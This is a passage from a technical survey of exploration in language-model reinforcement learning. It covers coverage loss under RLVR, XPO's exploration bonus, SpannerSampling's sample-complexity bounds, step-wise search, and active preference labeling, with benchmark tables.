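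Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, puts more weight on problems with few successes. With their settings, a problem with no success in eight counts about three times as much as a problem with one, and the method ignores problems with four or more. They compared it with a form of training that already gives wrong answers more weight than correct ones. Each cell gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and in 256:

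| Test | Base model | Ordinary schedule, 20 epochs | Stopped after 5 epochs | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% / 96.2% | 76.5% / 94.4% | 74.0% / 96.6% | 75.6% / 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% / 78.5% | 38.5% / 73.7% | 36.3% / 77.4% | 37.1% / 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% / 80.9% | 38.9% / 77.9% | 36.0% / 79.4% | 37.1% / 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% / 53.3% | 9.7% / 53.3% | 9.1% / 53.3% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

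Stopping after five epochs, or passes through the training problems, recovers much of the loss but lowers the one-attempt result by up to three points. Bayesian Boundary Gating preserves more of both coverage and the one-attempt result, but on three of the four tests its result at 256 attempts is within half a point of the base model's. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it gains ten points, which is three problems out of 30. This is good evidence that training can preserve coverage, but weaker evidence that training can extend it.

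*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches a similar result with another method. Most of that method's advantage came from retaining the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve. The paper argues that trainers should treat preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more reliable, and discovering new ones as separate tasks. It recommends the outside help described in earlier sections for discovering new solutions, such as stronger models, easier problems and supervision of individual steps.

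Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that training must run much longer, under better conditions. ProRL (2025), a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, periodically reset the reference policy because, as Huang and colleagues report, the KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference can come to dominate the objective and slow the updates. Longer training alone is unlikely to help. It lowered pass@256 in the GRPO run above, and in Chen and colleagues' ordinary run, going from 5 to 20 epochs raised first-attempt accuracy by 0.4 points while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Neither run used a KL penalty, so neither tests prolonged training with resets.

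### Fewer ways to the same answer

After training, a model can still solve the same problems but in fewer different ways. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counts the different ways in which a model solves each prompt. Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 new Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. Ordinary accuracy does not measure this loss of variety, but the loss matters when responses are collected repeatedly, because the next round has fewer kinds of response to choose from. Adding replay, which brings earlier responses back into training, reversed the loss without reducing accuracy.

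The missing solutions may be easier to recover than they appear from these counts. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training changed the probability of the opening step 11 to 16 times as much as it changed the later steps. The model could still finish solutions with other openings, but it had almost stopped producing those openings. Prompting for variety did not help. Interventions aimed at the opening, such as blending some of the trained weights with earlier ones, restored up to 38% of the lost coverage without changing first-attempt accuracy.

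If the same is true of career lists, a policy that now begins every list with "talk to your manager" might still write an excellent list that begins with exhaustion if someone supplies the first line. No one has counted the kinds of solution for a prompt like this, where it is harder to decide what makes two responses different.

A trainer can also keep the base policy and sample from both it and the trained policy. In the two-problem example, alternating between them takes about 1.2 draws for the easier problem and 95 for the harder one, compared with 1.1 and 1,000 for the trained policy alone.

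## Can a better search avoid the cost?

Best-of-$N$, GRPO and repeated collection all sample from a policy and rely on chance to produce a good response. Researchers call this passive exploration. In active exploration, the trainer chooses responses by how much it would learn from judging them. After judging forty career lists built around hobbies, a trainer learns little from another one, and much more from the first list that includes a question about whether the user is exhausted.

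Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count reward evaluations (responses that a person or program scores) separately from draws from the model. They prove that active exploration can make the number of evaluations independent of how rare excellent responses are, but that, in general, no method can do the same for the number of draws. The result matters most for tasks like the career prompt, where judging responses takes most of the effort.

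### Why passive search needs many evaluations

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that gave Rafailov and colleagues' paper its title, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution of the training objective:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

A policy's probabilities therefore imply a score for every response, up to a constant for each prompt. The trainer can fit those scores to the labeller's choices. In online DPO, the current policy generates two responses, a labeller picks the better one, the trainer refits the policy to all comparisons so far, and the cycle repeats.

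In the worst case, the number of evaluations this takes is at least proportional to

$$\min\left\{C_\infty,\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

where $C_\infty$ is the worst-case coverage coefficient, measured against the ideal policy $\pi^*$, and $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. The exponential term is a ceiling, because $\pi^*$ never multiplies a response's probability by more than $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ceiling is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$ and 485 million at $\beta=0.05$.

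Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) show in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that two possible responses are enough to cause this failure. Suppose the base policy almost always writes career list A instead of the better list B. The labeller then almost always compares A with A, which gives online DPO no information. At $\beta=0.01$, there is a base policy for which online DPO can run for 134,000 rounds and still, with a fixed probability, never come within an eighth of a point of the objective's best possible value.

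### Paying the policy to look elsewhere

Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the base policy writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. The trainer then looks for the policy that minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\sum_{(y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

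The right-hand sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The left-hand sum is the exploration bonus, which rewards the policy for giving low probability to responses that the base policy has already produced. When all comparisons have been between A and A, the DPO loss is the same for every policy, so the bonus alone determines which policy is chosen. The chosen policy gives A the least probability, so the next draw is probably B. The labeller then compares B with A, and the policy learns which is better.

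The bonus makes the policy optimistic. In the rearranged formula, $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on the prompt. If a policy gives a familiar response a low probability, its implied scores are consistent with a high value of $\beta\log Z(x)$, so a better response would have to exist. Either the policy finds that response, or the labeller's choice corrects the optimism.

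Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover everything the candidate policies might produce, rather than on how well the base policy covers good responses. In the example with A and B, that distribution produces each list half the time, so the relevant coefficient is at most 2 however rare B is. For the simplest family of policies, which describes each response by $d$ numbers, the number of comparisons grows roughly as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall. Huang and colleagues use the same kind of exploration in their theory of self-improvement without an outside judge, where it also removes the dependence on the base policy's coverage.

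Both proofs assume that the trainer can find the exact minimum in every round. This is trivial with two lists, but with all possible 200-token lists, the trainer can lower the probability of the familiar ones without learning which of the others to raise. The bonus also makes the minimisation non-convex, so a search that only moves downhill can get stuck before reaching the minimum. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

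### Why the draws remain

Foster and colleagues show that this difficulty is not specific to XPO. They study linear softmax policies:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta\big)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ features of the response, and training changes only the parameters $\theta$. This resembles a language model in which only the last layer is trained. The learner can get responses only by sampling from a policy, and it has access to the features of only those responses.

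The proof of the limit uses an example with a single prompt and one excellent response. The base policy writes a useless response nearly every time and the excellent one with a small probability, say one in 10,000. The excellent response earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0. The features of the excellent response form a direction $\theta^*$ that the learner doesn't know, while the features of all other responses are zero.

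A learner that knew $\theta^*$ could sample from $\pi_{\theta^*}$ and see the excellent response at once, because at $\beta=0.05$ the right direction multiplies that response's odds by 485 million. But the learner has to guess the direction, and in 8,000 dimensions almost every guess is nearly perpendicular to $\theta^*$. At most about one random direction in 22,000 raises the response's odds by even a factor of $e$, from one in 10,000 to 2.7 in 10,000. Guessing directions is therefore no better than drawing 10,000 responses from the base policy and waiting for the excellent one. The rewards don't guide the search either, because every failure scores zero.

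The theorem covers any method that succeeds on every problem of this type with a coverage coefficient of at most $C$. Such a method must either evaluate at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or make a number of draws at least proportional to

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2d/2},\;e^{1/(2\beta)},\;C\right\}$$

With the numbers above, the minimum is 10,000. The count excludes training and treats a draw from any $\pi_\theta$ the same as a draw from the base policy, so the bound would hold even if fine-tuning took no compute or time.

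The theorem allows for easier prompts. If the careers adviser can rank fair lists above poor ones, repeated collection can still reduce the number of draws. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use more than samples, such as Guo and colleagues' repair method, which uses the model's gradients and the reference answer, or partial solutions, which add knowledge from outside the policy. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a learner that also has access to each response's probability would face the same limit.

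### Judging only what is new

Their own method, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of evaluations low and accepts that the number of draws must grow with the coverage coefficient. It begins by drawing pairs of responses from the base policy and asking for rewards only when a pair is unlike those already judged. If $v$ is the difference between the features of the two responses, the novelty of the pair is

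$$v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i v_iv_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the judged pairs and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Take $\lambda=1$ and differences of length 1 for simplicity. A pair that differs in a completely new direction has a novelty of 1. After one judged pair in the same direction, it has a novelty of 1/2, and after ten, 1/11. There are only $d$ independent directions, so novel pairs eventually run out. The algorithm can keep drawing until rare responses turn up without sending many more to the judge.

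The algorithm then fits a reward model to the judged pairs. To select further responses, it draws from the base policy and keeps each response with probability proportional to $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward. It ignores the prediction for any response that lies in a direction the judged pairs hardly cover, so that a large overestimate can't make it search for something the base policy almost never writes. The judge scores the kept responses, the algorithm refits the reward model, and the process repeats.

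Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the costs for a shortfall of $\varepsilon\le\beta$ are

$$\text{evaluations}\approx\frac{d^2}{\beta\varepsilon},\qquad \text{draws}\approx\frac{C_\infty}{\beta^2}\,(\text{evaluations})^2$$

The number of evaluations doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient $C_\infty$, and the number of draws is proportional to it, as the lower bound requires. But the other factors are very large. With 100 features and $\beta=\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give a million evaluations, and $10^{14}$ draws for each unit of $C_\infty$. These are upper bounds, so the method might need far fewer of both, but the theorem only establishes what is possible in principle.

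The returned policy also takes a lot of compute to use, because it draws responses from the base policy and rejects most of them. It needs up to about $C_\infty$ draws to produce each response. To get excellent responses with little compute per response, the trainer would still have to fine-tune a model on them.

XPO has no such rejection step. Every response it sends for judgement comes directly from some $\pi_\theta$, and the same is true of any method that changes only the training objective. Foster and colleagues prove that no such method can keep both the number of evaluations and the running time manageable on every problem, even if the running time may grow polynomially with $e^{1/\beta}$. They assume the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that certain logic puzzles have no fast solution. They build one of these puzzles into the features, so that every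 $\pi_\theta$ produces a useless response nearly all the time unless $\theta$ almost solves the puzzle. SpannerSampling avoids the puzzle because it can sample from the base policy, which occasionally produces the useful responses, and discard the rest.

### Searching one step at a time

Text consists of many choices, and a search that can correct each one as it goes needs far fewer draws than the lower bound for sampling a whole response as a single choice.

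Suppose an excellent response takes ten steps and the base policy gets each right with probability 0.5. A whole response is right once in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ draws on average, or about 10,000 steps of text. If someone can check each step, the sampler can redraw it until it is right before moving on. Each step then takes two draws on average, so the whole response takes about 20 steps of text.

The saving depends on how accurately the check identifies partial responses that are still on track to become excellent. Checking that each step is valid is not enough, because a logically valid step in a proof may not help reach the conclusion. If the check accepts all right steps but also one in ten wrong steps, only 39% of finished responses are right throughout, and getting one takes about 47 sampled steps. If it accepts half of the wrong steps, getting one takes about 770.

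A trainer without such a check could try to build one by sampling continuations. But after a correct first step, only one continuation in 512 gets the other nine steps right, so testing that first step takes hundreds of continuations. VinePPO had an extreme form of this problem on Prakash and Buvanesh's graphs, where every continuation failed.

Foster and colleagues' step-by-step algorithm, MTSS, receives rewards only for complete responses and learns the value of partial ones. It fits the last step first and works backwards, restarting from partial responses it has already seen. The number of draws then depends on

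$$C_{\text{cond}}=\max\frac{\pi^*(\text{next step}\mid\text{prompt and steps so far})}{\pi_0(\text{next step}\mid\text{prompt and steps so far})}$$

where the maximum covers all prompts, partial responses and next steps. In the ten-step example, this coefficient is 2, while the coefficient for whole responses is 1,024. A step can be a single token or something longer, such as a lemma in a proof.

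However, MTSS needs a stronger assumption, that the ideal policy is itself a linear softmax policy at every step. The future value of a partial response is then a simple function of its features, so what the algorithm learns from poor openings also applies to good ones. A simple reward for the whole response does not guarantee that this assumption holds. MTSS's other resource requirements are also much higher than SpannerSampling's, and Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

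Particle methods apply step-by-step selection to many partial responses at once. In the ten-step example, a sampler could extend 16 partial responses by one step, drop the wrong ones, and copy the survivors until there are 16 again. After drawing 160 steps in total, it would have about eight correct responses, though many would share the same opening. Markov chain methods start from a finished response, rewrite part of it, and usually keep the change if the score improves. Particle methods need scores for partial responses, and Markov chain methods need scores that distinguish bad responses from slightly better ones. In the hidden-response problem, neither method would have useful scores to guide its search.

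For the career prompt, an adviser could choose between two versions of each idea as the model writes the list. That might take twenty short judgements instead of a thousand long ones. But some parts of the standard, such as covering both exhaustion and boredom, apply to the whole list, so the adviser can't enforce them by judging each idea on its own.

### Exploration bonuses in practice

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to follow instructions. Over three rounds of training, they compared XPO with the same procedure without the bonus. They also compared it with another team's published model, which was trained with the same prompts but with pairs made from the best and worst of eight responses. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, measures win rates on chat prompts.

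| Training | Draws per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.1% | 9.4% | 73.5% |
| Repeated DPO | 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% | 72.9% |
| XPO | 2 | 29.4% | 27.2% | 76.0% |
| Repeated DPO, best and worst of eight | 8 | 31.7% | 23.1% | 78.6% |

The bonus raised both chat scores by about two points, but Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these scores by three or four. XPO also came close to the best-and-worst-of-eight model with a quarter of the draws. The bonus does not account for all of that reduction, because plain DPO, also with two draws, beat the eight-draw model on Arena-Hard.

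*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applies a novelty measure like SpannerSampling's to real language models. The method averages the model's last-layer activations over all tokens of a response and compresses the result to 512 numbers, which serve as the response's features. For each problem, it draws a large pool of responses, picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the response least like those already chosen. A verifier checks only the chosen responses.

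With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% over random sampling on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The model still had to generate the full pool first, so the method reduced the number of evaluations but not the number of draws. Tuyls and colleagues point out that this makes it most useful where feedback comes from experts. If 1,000 career lists fell into 30 recognizably different kinds, the adviser could judge one of each in about half an hour instead of judging all of them in 16 hours. But an excellent list may use a familiar approach unusually well, and selecting for novelty could then exclude it as a near copy.

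They also added the novelty score to the reward during GRPO training. When every rollout in a group fails, the novelty scores still differ, so training pushes the policy towards unusual failures. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with GRPO alone did in 256. Across three mathematics tests, the method needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer attempts to match the result of GRPO alone at 256 attempts.

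This method reduces the number of draws needed from the trained model, but not during training, which uses the same kind of groups as before. The reduction also looks larger because the baseline is ordinary GRPO, which did worse than the base model when many attempts were allowed. Part of the gain comes from avoiding that decline.

In a smaller experiment, Tuyls and colleagues used the novelty measure to guide generation token by token. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this improved pass@k on MATH over ordinary sampling at large $k$. At that scale, the method needs fewer responses to reach the same pass@k, but each response takes more computation because the measure is calculated during generation.

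### Choosing which pairs people label

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger reduction in the number of labels needed. At Google DeepMind, they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on fewer than 20,000 comparisons, and it matched a model trained in the usual offline way on 200,000. They say earlier work on active exploration reported two- to fivefold gains.

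The reward model has several output heads, which allows it to distinguish responses that are similarly good from responses it hasn't yet learned to compare. If every head gives the first of two career lists a 50% chance of winning, the lists are probably equally good, and the adviser's choice would be close to a coin toss. If half the heads give it a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which heads are right. The algorithm uses this uncertainty to choose which responses to compare, and updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts.

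Exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold gain. Some of the gain comes from frequent updates, since the offline baseline collects all its comparisons from the starting policy. Another part comes from adding a small positive number to every training signal, which stopped the policy from collapsing partway through training.

The total number of draws hardly changes. The version with frequent updates but no uncertainty model makes 32 draws per label: 16 for the prompt with the labelled pair and 16 for another prompt used only to train the policy. If the full method also makes 32, it needs 640,000 draws for 20,000 labels. The offline method makes about four draws per label, or about 800,000 for 200,000 labels.

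A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, made the choices in these experiments and then judged the trained policies. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion offline labels. Their training set has 200,000 prompts, so the projection for the offline method extends 5,000 times beyond the data.

Other researchers choose pairs without changing how the policy trains. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrow the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records. Their method also estimates how much each comparison would reveal. It did significantly better than random pairing when few labels were available. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each response's quality and its uncertainty, and uses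 both to choose the next pair. It reports strong results with fewer labels than fixed pairing rules need. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels needed, which is lower for easier problems.

All of these methods need fewer labels, but they can only choose pairs from responses that the model has already written. If none of a thousand career lists is excellent, choosing pairs differently won't produce one that is. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same limit for reinforcement learning in general, where a learner must reach a sequence of actions by exploring before anyone can label it.

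A trainer can also save labels by reusing old reward models. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) collect some of their responses from policies trained on flawed reward models, favouring the policies that perform best according to current human feedback. They justify this by proving that, under a KL penalty, a policy that scores close enough to the best possible on the training objective also covers the ideal policy's responses well.

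The weaker the penalty, the closer a policy must come to the best possible objective before the proof guarantees good coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$, a policy within 0.1 of the best possible objective has an average coverage coefficient below 2. At $\beta=0.1$, the proof gives the same guarantee only for policies within about $2\times10^{-10}$. So a weak penalty lets training make rare responses common, but it also makes a high objective value almost useless as a sign that the policy still writes them.
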